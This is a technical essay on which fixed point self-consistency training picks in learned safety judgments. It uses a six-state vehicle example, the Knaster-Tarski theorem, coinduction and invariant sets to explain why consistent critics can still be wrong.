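# Which solution self-consistency training selects in learned safety judgments

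## Safety judgments defined in terms of themselves

A safety judgment is a verdict on whether a system can still avoid a specified failure, such as a crash, a fall or an emptied bank account. Engineers who build robots, and more recently guardrails for AI agents, often train a model to make these judgments, and they often have few outside labels to train it on. They can instead use a rule that every correct judgment satisfies: a situation is safe if it is not already a failure and some available action leads to another safe situation. Because this rule defines "safe" in terms of itself, the model's judgment of the next situation can serve as the training target for its judgment of the current one, a method called self-consistency training. However, several different sets of judgments can satisfy the rule perfectly, and some of them are useless. Which set the model learns depends on training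 choices that the rule leaves open.

### Why the definition is recursive

A useful safety judgment has to mark a situation as unsafe once failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed, but no steering or braking will prevent it. Checking each situation only for whether failure has already happened would be simpler, but it would miss this car. The judgment also has to mark as unsafe every earlier position from which all choices lead to this one.

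Looking one step ahead does not fix this. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, had language models steer a simulated car around obstacles and trained a monitor on 200,000 examples, each labelled only by whether the next state was a failure. When the monitor raised an alarm, a recovery policy took over. One recovery policy they tried reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but behind the one-step monitor it hardly raised the success rate, because the alarms came too late for any recovery. A monitor they trained on long-run outcomes, paired with its own recovery policy, had the highest success rate with every driving model they tested. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, report a similar gap for newer agents built on large language models, where safety violations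 occurred later in the run even after a sandbox had verified the predicted outcome of an individual action.

One could instead run or simulate every situation to its end. That takes a lot of time or computation, and it is impossible for a system that never stops. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who train safety values for humanoid robots in *λ-Reachability*, note that targets taken from whole trajectories vary a great deal and require complete runs. Forecasting the distant future with a model is also difficult, since Zhao and colleagues found that predictions of risk get substantially worse as the horizon grows. In principle, the recursive definition avoids both problems. It needs only one observed step, because the verdict on the next state stands in for the rest of the future. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) explain in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that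 this works because, after one step, the remaining problem has exactly the same form as the original.

### The operator Φ and its fixed points

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is a choice available there. To keep things simple, let each action lead to exactly one next state. The *failure set* F contains the states to avoid. A judgment sorts all states into safe and unsafe, and its *safe set* S holds the ones it calls safe. The *consistency operator* Φ takes a candidate safe set and applies the definition to it once:

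Φ(S) = { states s outside F from which at least one action leads into S }

Φ returns what the definition would imply about each state if S were right about the states that come next, so its output is not necessarily the truth about safety. When S = Φ(S), the safe set is a *fixed point*, meaning that applying the definition again changes nothing and the judgment is perfectly self-consistent.

In the theory of safety games, where a controller tries to avoid failure whatever its environment does, this operator is called the "controllable predecessor". *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) uses a version in which the chosen action has to work for every observation that might follow. Li and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with the probability of never failing, which is zero at a failure state and elsewhere equals the expected probability at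 the next state. They call this equation the "safety self-consistency condition". Their equation for the best achievable probability reduces to S = Φ(S) when moves are deterministic, the action can be chosen freely and verdicts are only 0 or 1.

Castellano and colleagues work with yes-or-no verdicts from the start, but they attach them to pairs of state and action and write 1 for *unsafe*:

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

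Here i(s) is 1 at failure states and 0 elsewhere, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. Let S be the set of states with at least one action for which b is 0. A state is in S exactly when it is not a failure state and at least one of its actions leads to a state in S, so S = Φ(S) again.

Control theorists call the desired solution the viability kernel. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of states from which some control policy can keep the system out of the failure set for all time, whatever disturbances occur. The viability kernel is a fixed point of Φ, but usually not the only one.

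### Six states, four consistent answers

A small example shows the surplus. A vehicle at p is parked and can stay there. From q, it can move to p or d. States r1 and r2 each lead only to the other, so a vehicle in either one alternates between them forever. From d, a vehicle can move only to c, which is the crash state and the only member of F.

| State | Can move to | Condition for a consistent safe set S |
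|---|---|---|
| p | p | p is in S exactly when p is in S |
| q | p, d | q is in S exactly when p or d is in S |
| r1 | r2 | r1 is in S exactly when r2 is in S |
| r2 | r1 | r2 is in S exactly when r1 is in S |
| d | c | d is in S exactly when c is in S |
| c | (failure) | c is never in S |

Start from the bottom. The crash is always out, so d is out too. With d gone, q goes wherever p goes. The two r states go together. That leaves two free choices, whether to admit p and whether to admit the loop, and nothing in the table settles either. Of the 64 possible safe sets, exactly four are therefore consistent:

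- the empty set
- {p, q}
- {r1, r2}
- {p, q, r1, r2}

Φ({p, q}) = {p, q}. Both p and q are in the result because each has a move to p. The other states are excluded because the loop states lead only to each other, d leads to the crash, and the crash is a failure. The set {p} is not a fixed point, because q can move to p and Φ therefore adds q. Neither is {r1}, since Φ({r1}) = {r2}.

All four sets are equally consistent, but only {p, q, r1, r2}, which contains the other three, is the correct set of states where the crash is avoidable. The set {p, q} is wrong about two states, and the empty set is wrong about four.

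Castellano and colleagues prove that every nonempty fixed point is a region in which some policy can stay forever without failing, and which no state outside can reach. They call these regions "maximal", meaning closed to entry from outside rather than largest. The set {p, q} meets both conditions, since neither the loop nor d leads into it, but it leaves out two states that never crash.

The whole difficulty comes from the first row of the table, where the only support for calling p safe is that p is safe. The loop has the same structure with one more state. Φ treats a parked car and an endlessly circling one alike, so if the parked car seems more clearly safe, that impression comes from the word "parked".

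### Zero loss means consistent

A *safety critic* is a learned function that predicts whether failure is still avoidable from a state or after an action. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained an early one to estimate the probability of future failure for a given state and action. The training used dynamic programming, which computes the estimate for each state from the estimates for the states that follow.

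A critic's output at state s is f(s), a number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). Self-consistency training computes a target y(s) from the critic itself. The target is 0 at a failure state, and at any other state it is the largest value of f among the states that one action can reach. The loss is the average of (f(s) − y(s))² over the training data, and training adjusts f to reduce this loss.

Chen and colleagues describe the standard update, which moves the value of a state part of the way towards a target that includes the current estimate for the next state. They point out that this estimate is typically inaccurate early in training. Castellano and colleagues instead treat the task as classification. Their program labels stored transitions with the network's own outputs and trains the network until it reproduces every label. Because training changes the network, the program then recomputes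 the labels and retrains, stopping when the network's predictions agree with the new labels it produced. They also hold some examples fixed as known to be safe, and these examples serve as anchor data.

If the loss is zero on every state, we can conclude only that f equals its own target everywhere. In the six-state example, f must then be 0 at c and d, have the same value x at p and q, and have the same value y around the loop, at r1 and r2. Both x and y can be any number from 0 to 1. A critic with x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, for example, has exactly zero loss and no gradient to change it. The possible pairs (x, y) form a square, and its corners are the four consistent safe sets.

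Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, describe the same thing for the related problem of reaching a goal. On a closed loop that the system never leaves, every constant value satisfies the recursive equation, and training from samples may settle on an arbitrary one. In their smallest example, a state has two actions, one that stays put and one that reaches the goal with probability one half. Any value of one half or more for staying put satisfies the equation, so a learner can come to prefer the action that never reaches the goal.

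The distinction between consistency and correctness is older in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the consequences of its actions. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between a value estimate and the one recomputed from the next step, with the value error, which is the estimate's distance from the true value. The paper studies ordinary discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less and the Bellman equation has a unique solution as long as the data cover all relevant transitions. If one is missing, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed. In the paper's two-state example, every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If the first state is assigned the value C and the second C/γ, where γ is the discount factor,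 the Bellman error on the data is zero, but the value error at the first state is C, which can be arbitrarily large.

The problem also appeared in their experiments on standard benchmarks. With a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated, the method that minimised Bellman error directly had the lowest Bellman error but a higher value error than an iterative method. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) reports both errors for a problem with a known optimum. With the most data, the mean Bellman residual fell to 0.019, while the values used as targets were still 0.215 away from the optimum on average. Part of that gap is deliberate, since the method builds some pessimism into its targets, so the elevenfold ratio overstates the accidental error.

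Consistency determines safety judgments of the kind Φ describes less fully than it determines discounted rewards. The six-state example has four consistent answers even when the training set contains every transition, and missing data only add more. Without the step from d to c, nothing in the training set constrains d, so the number of consistent safe sets doubles to eight. Four of those include d, although a vehicle there is one move from a crash it cannot avoid.

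### Two trivial solutions

The trivial solutions are the fixed points that ignore the input. There are two candidates, "everything unsafe" and "everything safe", and they survive under different conditions.

If everything is unsafe, the safe set is empty. The empty set is a fixed point of Φ in every system, because no action leads into a set with no members, so Φ(∅) = ∅. Castellano and colleagues call this the spurious fixed point. A critic that learns it labels every action unsafe. Adding more transitions to the data will not reveal the problem, because these labels are consistent with every transition.

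The "everything safe" solution is more fragile. Applying Φ to the full set of six states removes c, because c is a failure, and applying Φ again removes d. A single failure state rules out this solution in any system. It survives only where the definition contains no failure term and every state has at least one action. If the words "not a failure" are deleted from the definition and the crash state leads to itself, the six-state example has eight consistent safe sets: the original four, and each of those four with q, d and c added. One of the eight is "everything safe". Another is {q, d, c}, which labels the crash and the states leading to it safe and the parked car unsafe.

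Some training schemes have no failure term. For example, a language-model judge might be trained only to give the same verdict on two phrasings of the same question. Such a judge has zero loss if it always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe". More generally, reversing every verdict leaves the loss unchanged, so agreement alone cannot establish which answer should mean "safe". With Φ, the same reversal usually fails. In the six-state example, reversing the correct answer makes the safe set {d, c}, which the failure term rules out immediately.

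## The Knaster-Tarski theorem and the range of solutions

One of the four consistent safe sets in the six-state example contains all the others, and one lies inside all the others. Every system to which Φ applies has a largest and a smallest consistent safe set in this sense. This follows from the Knaster-Tarski theorem. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved the first version in 1927, showing that a map from sets to sets has at least one fixed point if enlarging the input never removes anything from the output. The general version, which Tarski (1955) published in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, also describes how the fixed points are arranged.

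### Orders, lattices and monotone maps

A *partial order* is a relation ≤ that satisfies three rules. Every x has x ≤ x. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same. Inclusion between safe sets satisfies all three, where S ⊆ T means that everything safe under S is also safe under T. The order is partial because some pairs of sets, such as {p, q} and {r1, r2}, have no ranking, since neither contains the other.

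A *complete lattice* is a partial order in which every collection of elements, even an infinite one, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For sets, these are the union and the intersection, so the 64 possible safe sets in the example form a complete lattice with the empty set at the bottom and the set of all six states at the top. The numbers from 0 to 1 also form a complete lattice, although the real numbers as a whole do not, because there is no largest one. Hasuo (2024), in *Abstract and Concrete Model Checking*, extends this from numbers to functions that assign each state a number from 0 to 1, where one function is below another if it is no larger at any state. The outputs of a safety critic are functions of this kind, so the theorem applies to graded verdicts as well as yes-or-no ones.

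A map f is *monotone* if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Φ is monotone because an action that leads into S also leads into every set that contains S. A rule with an "unless" may not be monotone, because calling one state safe can make another unsafe. The theorem does not apply to rules that are not monotone.

### The theorem and half of its proof

Let f be a monotone map from a complete lattice to itself. The theorem states that f has at least one fixed point and that its fixed points form a complete lattice under the same order. The greatest fixed point is the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ f(x). The least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all x with f(x) ≤ x.

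The half of the theorem about the greatest fixed point has a short proof for Φ. Call a set S *self-supporting* if S ⊆ Φ(S), which means that every member of S is outside F and has an action leading to a member of S. Let G be the union of all self-supporting sets.

1. Take any self-supporting S. It lies inside G, so Φ(S) ⊆ Φ(G) because Φ is monotone. Therefore S ⊆ Φ(S) ⊆ Φ(G). Since this holds for every set in the union, G ⊆ Φ(G).
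2. Apply Φ to both sides to get Φ(G) ⊆ Φ(Φ(G)). So Φ(G) is itself self-supporting, which makes it one of the sets in the union, and Φ(G) ⊆ G.
3. The two inclusions give G = Φ(G). Every other fixed point is self-supporting and so lies inside G, which makes G the greatest.

Tarski gets the least fixed point by running the same argument with the order reversed.

The six-state example has six self-supporting sets: the four fixed points, {p}, and {p, r1, r2}. The last two fail to be fixed points only because Φ adds q to them. The union of all six is {p, q, r1, r2}.

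Hasuo proves in two steps that G is the correct answer in every system. First, every state from which some infinite path avoids failure has a move to another such state, so these states form a self-supporting set and lie inside G. Second, every member of G has a move to a member of G, and following these moves forever traces an infinite path that never fails.

Because every fixed point lies inside G, a yes-or-no judgment that is perfectly consistent on complete data never labels a doomed state safe, so all its mistakes are false alarms. This is not guaranteed when the data lack a step such as the one from d to c.

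The least fixed point of Φ is the empty set. Φ preserves unions, because an action leads into S ∪ T exactly when it leads into S or into T, and Hasuo points out that the least fixed point of a map that preserves all unions is the bottom of the lattice. The solutions therefore range from the empty set, which means every state is unsafe, up to the correct answer. If failure is avoidable from at least one state, these two differ, so the definition has at least two solutions.

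### The four solutions as a diamond

Drawn with larger sets above smaller ones, the fixed points of the example look like this:

```
          {p, q, r1, r2}
            /        \
       {p, q}      {r1, r2}
            \        /
             (empty)
```

Because the fixed points form a lattice, any two of them have a smallest fixed point above both and a largest fixed point below both. For Φ, the smallest fixed point above both is their union. If two critics are each consistent, then the combined judgment that labels a state safe whenever either critic does is also consistent, and by the earlier argument it still labels no doomed state safe.

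The intersection of two fixed points may not be a fixed point. Suppose a vehicle at a fork can move to either of two parking spaces, a or b, and stay there. The fixed points again form a diamond, with {fork, a} and {fork, b} in the middle. Their intersection is {fork}, which is not a fixed point because neither of the fork's actions leads back to the fork. The largest fixed point contained in both is the empty set. So if a designer calls a state safe only when two consistent critics both call it safe, the combined judgment may be inconsistent, even though the rule sounds cautious.

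### Each solution is a choice of loops

In a finite system with deterministic moves, we can determine exactly which sets are fixed points. The description below is derived from the definition of Φ, though published results on Boolean networks, discussed below, cover much of it. A *failure-free loop* is a sequence of moves that returns to its starting state without touching F. A vehicle that can stay parked counts as a loop of length one.

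Suppose S is a fixed point and s is one of its members. Some action leads from s to another member of S, from there to another, and so on. There are finitely many states, so this path eventually revisits a state, and the part between the two visits is a failure-free loop inside S. Every member of S can therefore reach such a loop without failing.

If a state outside F has a move into S, then it belongs to Φ(S), which equals S. By induction, S contains every state that can reach one of its loops without failing. Together, the two arguments show that S consists of exactly those states. Conversely, the states in any collection of failure-free loops, together with every state that can reach one of the loops without failing, form a fixed point.

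The choice of which loops to judge safe therefore determines the whole fixed point. The six-state example has two loops, the parked car at p and the circuit between r1 and r2. Judging neither, either one, or both safe gives the four solutions.

The choices can constrain one another. If a vehicle can get from loop A to loop B without failing, then calling B safe requires calling A safe too, though A can be called safe without B. Ten loops that cannot reach one another give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed points, while ten loops in a line, each able to reach the next, give only 11.

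Suppose we add one move to the example, so that a vehicle at r1 can also drive to p and park. If p is called safe, r1 and r2 must now be called safe too, so {p, q} is no longer consistent. The three remaining solutions are the empty set, {r1, r2} and {p, q, r1, r2}, which form a line instead of a diamond. The new move eliminates one of the wrong solutions without changing which states are truly safe.

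The nearest published theorem is about Boolean networks, which are collections of on-off variables that update one another. *Dynamical properties of disjunctive Boolean networks* (Gadouleau, 2021) studies networks in which each variable becomes the OR of certain others. Φ is such a network, since a state's new verdict is "safe" if at least one of its next states is judged "safe", and a failure state is an OR of nothing, which is always 0. Gadouleau proves that the fixed points are exactly the sets closed under reachability, provided that every variable lies on a cycle. Applying this to Φ requires reversing the arrows, because verdicts pass backwards along moves. The cycle condition also excludes q, d and c, so the general case needs the argument above.

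*The Dynamics of Conjunctive and Disjunctive Boolean Networks* (Jarrah, Laubenbacher and Veliz-Cuba, 2008) gives a method for counting the fixed points of these networks. The method groups variables that can all reach one another, since these share a value at any fixed point, and then counts the fixed points from the order in which the groups can influence each other. One example in the paper has six variables in three groups arranged in a line, and it has four fixed points, which agrees with the rule for loops in a line. The method assumes that no variable is constant, so before using it for Φ, one would have to remove the failure states and any states from which every path ends in failure.

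*Lattice Structures for Attractors I* (2013) calls the admissible choices of groups "down-sets" of a finite partial order, which are collections that include everything below each of their members. Down-sets also form a lattice, under union and intersection. At the fork, the intersection of the choices "only a" and "only b" is the empty choice, which corresponds to the empty safe set. Intersecting the choices therefore gives the right answer here, but intersecting the safe sets does not.

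### Counting unsafe states instead

Many authors collect unsafe states rather than safe ones, and this turns the lattice upside down. Let B be the set of states a judgment calls unsafe. The same recursive definition then becomes:

Ψ(B) = F together with every state from which all actions lead into B

"At least one action" has become "all actions" because a state is unsafe only when no action keeps the system safe. A safe set S satisfies S = Φ(S) exactly when its complement B satisfies B = Ψ(B). Taking complements reverses inclusion, so the largest safe set is the complement of the smallest unsafe set.

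| Judgment | Safe set S | Unsafe set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | {p, q, r1, r2}, the greatest | {d, c}, the least |
| Everything unsafe | empty, the least | all six states, the greatest |

The meaning of "least fixed point" therefore depends on whether the author is collecting safe or unsafe states. Castellano and colleagues write 1 for unsafe, so in their notation the correct solution is the least and the spurious one is the greatest. Hasuo proves the general law behind the table for any monotone map on a lattice with an order-reversing complement. Jarrah and colleagues give a version for networks, in which swapping 0 and 1 turns a network of ORs into a network of ANDs with identical dynamics.

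Filling a table with zeros before training therefore marks every state as unsafe under one convention and safe under the other.

The names of the one-sided conditions also vary. Cousot and Cousot (1979) call a set with S ⊆ Φ(S) "prefixed" in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, while Hasuo calls it "postfixed".

### Reaching the two ends by iteration

Tarski's formula for the greatest fixed point is not a practical recipe, because it asks for the union of all self-supporting sets, and a system with n states has 2ⁿ candidates to check. Cousot and Cousot describe Tarski's definition as "not constructive". The usual alternative, which they trace to the logician Stephen Kleene, is to pick a starting set and apply the map over and over. Here is what happens in the six-state example from four starting sets:

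| Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty | empty |
| {p, q, r1, r2, d, c} | {p, q, r1, r2, d} | {p, q, r1, r2} | {p, q, r1, r2} |
| {p} | {p, q} | {p, q} | {p, q} |
| {r1} | {r2} | {r1} | {r2} |

From the bottom nothing ever happens, because the empty set is already a fixed point.

Starting from the set of all states, the first round removes c, the second removes d, and the third changes nothing. The first round keeps d because the starting set still counts c as safe. After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which a vehicle can stay out of failure now and for the next n − 1 moves. Every round before the last removes at least one state, so in a system with a million states, at most a million rounds can change the set. Collecting unsafe states with Ψ, starting from the empty set, gives the complements of the same sets,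 first {c}, then {d, c}, then no change.

In the third row, iteration starts from a self-supporting set. Cousot and Cousot prove that iteration can only enlarge such a set, and that it stops at the least fixed point containing the starting set. Starting with the parked car yields {p, q} and leaves out the loop at r1 and r2, because neither state can move to p.

In the last row, calling only r1 safe makes r2 safe and r1 unsafe in the next round, and the two verdicts then swap forever. Gadouleau reviews a result that in a network where every node can reach every other, the period of such an oscillation must divide the greatest common divisor of the loop lengths. The only loop here has length two, so a period of two is possible. If a vehicle at r1 could also wait there for one move, the system would have loops of lengths one and two, and {r1} would become {r1, r2} after one round and stay there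 instead of oscillating.

In infinite systems, iteration needs an extra condition. Kleene's theorem applies to maps that are *continuous*, meaning that for any growing sequence of sets, applying the map to their union gives the same result as applying it to each set and then taking the union. For such a map, the union of all the rounds from the bottom is the least fixed point. Iteration from the top needs the same condition, but with shrinking sequences and intersections. Both conditions always hold in a finite system, because a growing or shrinking sequence eventually stops changing.

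Φ always meets the continuity condition for iteration from the bottom, where it is of no use, but it can fail the condition for iteration from the top. For example, suppose a state has infinitely many actions, and action number n leads into a corridor that ends in a crash after n moves. After any finite number of rounds, some corridor is long enough to keep the starting state in the safe set, even though every action eventually leads to a crash. Applying Φ once more to the intersection of all the finite rounds removes the starting state, because the intersection contains no corridor state for it to move to. Cousot and Cousot remove the need for continuity in this way, by letting the iteration continue past infinity for as many further rounds as it needs.

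The problem cannot arise if every state has finitely many actions. A state that survives every round has, for each round, an action that leads into the set remaining just before that round. Since the state has finitely many actions, one of them must work for infinitely many rounds, and because the sets only shrink, that action works for every round.

### Why Banach's theorem gives a single answer

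Reinforcement learning usually relies on a different theorem, Stefan Banach's, which concerns distance rather than order. A map T is a *contraction* if, for some number γ below 1, applying T to any two points leaves them at most γ times as far apart as before. T leaves fixed points where they are, so the distance between any two of them must be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if it is zero. A contraction therefore has at most one fixed point. If the space has no missing limit points, Banach's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists and that applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting point.

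We can measure the distance between two critics by the largest gap between their outputs at any state. Computing new self-consistency targets never increases this distance, but it may not reduce it either. In the six-state example, the zero-loss critic with 0.7 at p and q and 0.2 on the loop remains 0.7 away from the critic that gives every state 0, after any number of rounds. Φ is not a contraction because the smallest factor that bounds how it scales distances is 1. A factor below 1 would guarantee a single solution instead of allowing many.

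The operator of Rao and colleagues shows this on a single parked car. Their safety value depends on a margin g, which is negative at failure states. For a state whose only action is to stay put, their equation for the value V reduces to

V = (1 − γ)g + γ · min(g, V)

For a parked car, the only solution when γ is below 1 is V = g, so a car with a positive margin has a positive value and counts as safe. When γ is exactly 1, the equation becomes V = min(g, V), which every number up to g satisfies, including negative ones that would label the car unsafe. Discounting makes the solution unique by changing the equation, which is why Rao and colleagues identify the safe set in the limit as γ approaches 1.

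### What the theorem leaves open

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a greatest and a least solution exist, but it does not determine which solution a learner will reach. The training loss is zero at every fixed point and does not depend on the order that singles out the correct answer.

The theorem applies to Φ, not to the program that trains a neural network to imitate it. Each training step adjusts parameters that many states share, so raising the value of one state can lower the value of another. Such an update need not be monotone, so the guarantees about iterating from above or below may not hold for training. A network that initially classifies every state as safe may still end up classifying some states as unsafe that Φ would have kept.

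## Coinduction and when circular support is legitimate

In the six-state example, a vehicle at r1 is safe because it can move to r2, and a vehicle at r2 is safe because it can move to r1. This circular reasoning gives the right answer because a vehicle that alternates between the two states never crashes, although circular reasoning usually proves nothing. *Coinduction* is a method of proof that allows such circular support. It is sound for some recursive definitions, including that of safety, but gives false answers for others.

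### The coinduction rule

To show that a state s is in the greatest fixed point of Φ, it is enough to find a set S that contains s and satisfies S ⊆ Φ(S). The greatest fixed point is the union of all such self-supporting sets, so it contains S.

The set {r1, r2} is enough to prove r1 safe, because neither state is a failure and each has a move to the other. The same checks prove r2 safe.

The set {r1} would not work, because the only move from r1 leads out of it. A failed attempt rules out only that set, so the state may still be safe. Every attempt fails for d, because any self-supporting set containing d would also have to contain c, which is a failure state.

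*An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2012) uses the rule to prove that a process P1 can run forever. P1 can turn into P2 and P2 can turn back into P1, so the set {P1, P2} is enough for the proof. Adding two more processes that also run forever gives another correct proof, with more to check. An attempt that goes from P1 to P3 and then to P5 fails because P5 has no moves.

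*Practical Coinduction* (Kozen and Silva, 2012) lets a proof assume its own conclusion only after the proof has made progress by observing another piece of the infinite object. With Φ, progress means checking that the current state is not a failure and then making a move. The rule therefore does not permit "r1 is safe because r1 is safe". By the time the argument returns to r1, both states on the loop have been checked. The parked car at p is the shortest case, with one check and one move back to p.

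### Why the loop needs no base case

A proof by induction starts from cases that hold outright and derives the others from them. Φ has no such cases, since even the parked car is safe only if its next state is. In general, if every rule has at least one premise, the smallest set that satisfies the rules is empty (Sangiorgi sets this as an exercise). Requiring a base case for safety therefore means judging every state unsafe, even those in harmless loops.

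As Kozen and Silva put it, induction requires a good reason to accept a property, whereas coinduction accepts the property unless there is a good reason to reject it. Accepting safety by default is reasonable when every state has finitely many actions, because a finite tree of moves can then prove that any unsafe state is unsafe. Every sequence of moves from such a state reaches a failure within some fixed number of steps. For d, the tree is a single move to c. A safe state has no such tree, because at least one sequence of moves from it goes on forever without failing.

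Kozen and Silva rely on the same asymmetry when they compare infinite sequences in dictionary order. If two sequences are in the wrong order, the error appears at some finite position. Proving that no position contains such an error therefore proves the order is right, and the proof doesn't need a last letter to start from.

One application of Φ is enough to check that a set is self-supporting, and therefore that its states are safe, however long the system will run. Hasuo points out that finding a good candidate set is a separate problem, and that any search heuristic can be used because a bad guess will fail the check. Confirming that a state is unsafe by iterating from the set of all states may take nearly as many rounds as there are states.

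### Invariant sets in control

Control engineers routinely use the coinduction rule under other names. A *controlled invariant set* is a set of non-failure states in which a controller can keep the system forever, so it is self-supporting. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) defines the largest such set as the union of all of them, as Tarski's formula does. For systems without a controller, *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) describes the corresponding set as the unique maximal fixed point of its map. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes that the largest controlled invariant set is also the viability kernel and the region from which a player can win a safety game.

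The rule can identify every safe state, provided one can find the right set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this for systems with random moves. Suppose a fixed policy avoided failure with certainty from a state outside the largest invariant set. The states that the policy could reach would form another invariant set, and combining the two would give a larger invariant set, which is a contradiction.

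For complex systems, the largest set is often too difficult to compute. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), on controlling an object's orientation, therefore looks for smaller invariant sets with known control laws. These smaller sets cause some false alarms, but they contain no doomed states because they all lie inside the largest set.

An invariant set can then serve as the basis for a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action a controller proposes and changes it if necessary. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also describes predictive filters, which avoid building a large set. Before accepting an action, they look for a finite backup plan that ends in a small invariant set. In the six-state example, the plan "move from q to p" and the small set {p} would be enough for q. Together they make {p, q}, which is self-supporting, so the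 filter constructs a coinductive proof as it runs.

Working from a list of known unsafe states and accepting everything else is riskier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* warns that if the list is incomplete, an action that avoids every state on it may still lead to a violation later. A filter whose list contained only c would let a vehicle move from q to d. Engineers can also learn invariant sets from data, though they may lose the guarantee if they use discounting during training.

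### The case for the greatest fixed point

The argument that a safety judgment should aim for the greatest fixed point has four premises:

1. The failure set F contains every outcome to avoid.
2. The moves that Φ uses are the moves the system really has.
3. The rule is monotone.
4. The requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, with no further requirement that something good does.

If all four premises hold, the greatest fixed point contains exactly the states from which the system can avoid failure forever. Any smaller fixed point adds false alarms without preventing any failures. In practice, each premise can be false.

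Designers can rarely list every failure in advance, and coinduction treats any they omit as acceptable. If F is empty in the six-state example and a crashed vehicle stays at c, the greatest of the eight fixed points labels every state safe, including c. Putting doubtful states into F is a better remedy than choosing a smaller fixed point. Φ gives no basis for preferring the fixed points that exclude c, and the empty set, which does exclude it, also labels the parked car unsafe. Enlarging F can only shrink the greatest fixed point, and it removes exactly the states that cannot avoid the added failures. This only partly answers the objection, because designers can't add a failure they haven't thought of.

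Mistakes about where moves lead are just as serious. Suppose the model of the system has r2 leading to r1, but in reality r2 leads to d. The set {r1, r2} still passes the coinduction check, although a vehicle at r1 is three moves from a crash. One remedy is to require an action that keeps the system in the set for every next state the designer considers possible. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* does this by requiring safety under every disturbance in a given range. The modified rule is still monotone, so it has a greatest fixed point and the same proof method applies.

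Requiring certain safety forever can rule out every state, though. If every move carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, a vehicle has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand moves, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. Labeling every state unsafe is then correct. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the system can stay safe with high probability over a finite horizon. This is more useful for a noisy system, but it doesn't show that the system can stay safe forever.

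Monotonicity fails when one safe verdict counts against another. Suppose two robots share a corridor with room for one, and a designer writes that it is safe for either robot to enter exactly when it is not safe for the other. The consistent answers are "only the first may enter" and "only the second may enter". Neither contains the other, so there is no greatest fixed point. Each answer passes the coinduction check on its own, but combining them would send both robots in.

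The designer can often repair such a rule by describing both robots in a single state and putting "both in the corridor" into F. The ordinary Φ then applies. The mu-calculus, a logic for stating properties of systems that move between states, prevents the problem through its grammar. Bradfield and Walukiewicz, in *The mu-calculus and model-checking*, allow "not" only in front of basic facts, which guarantees that every rule is monotone. This restriction permits "not a failure" but rules out "not judged safe".

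The greatest fixed point correctly classifies a delivery vehicle as safe even if it circles between r1 and r2 and never delivers anything. Calling the vehicle unsafe would be a false alarm. Anyone who objects to the last premise on these grounds is asking for a second property, that the delivery eventually happens, and the greatest fixed point is the wrong choice for that property.

### When something has to happen

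Mastroeni and Giacobazzi (2010), in *An Abstract Interpretation-based Model for Safety Semantics*, describe the usual distinction between *safety* properties, which require that nothing bad happens, and *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "A reviewer eventually checks this file" is a liveness property. A monitor can enforce a safety property by stopping a program that is about to violate it. It cannot enforce a liveness property this way, because any unfinished run could still satisfy the requirement. Even if a file has waited a thousand days, the reviewer may still check it tomorrow. The absence of finite evidence against the file is therefore uninformative, and the presumption behind coinduction is no longer justified.

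For example, suppose a file can be in one of three states. From the tray, the reviewer can check it or leave it there until tomorrow. A file that has slipped into the drawer stays in the drawer. A checked file stays checked. Let C contain the states in which the reviewer has checked the file, and define:

Λ(S) = C together with every state from which at least one action leads into S

Λ expresses "the reviewer has checked it, or can move it to a state from which a check will follow". Iteration from the two ends gives different results:

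| Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | {checked} | {checked, tray} | {checked, tray} |
| {checked, tray, drawer} | {checked, tray, drawer} | {checked, tray, drawer} | {checked, tray, drawer} |

The greatest fixed point includes the drawer, because a file there always has a next state that is also included. The same circular support correctly proved r1 safe, but here it leads to the false conclusion that the file will be reviewed. The least fixed point gives the right answer because it starts from a base case, the checked file, and includes another state only if a finite number of moves leads from that state to a check.

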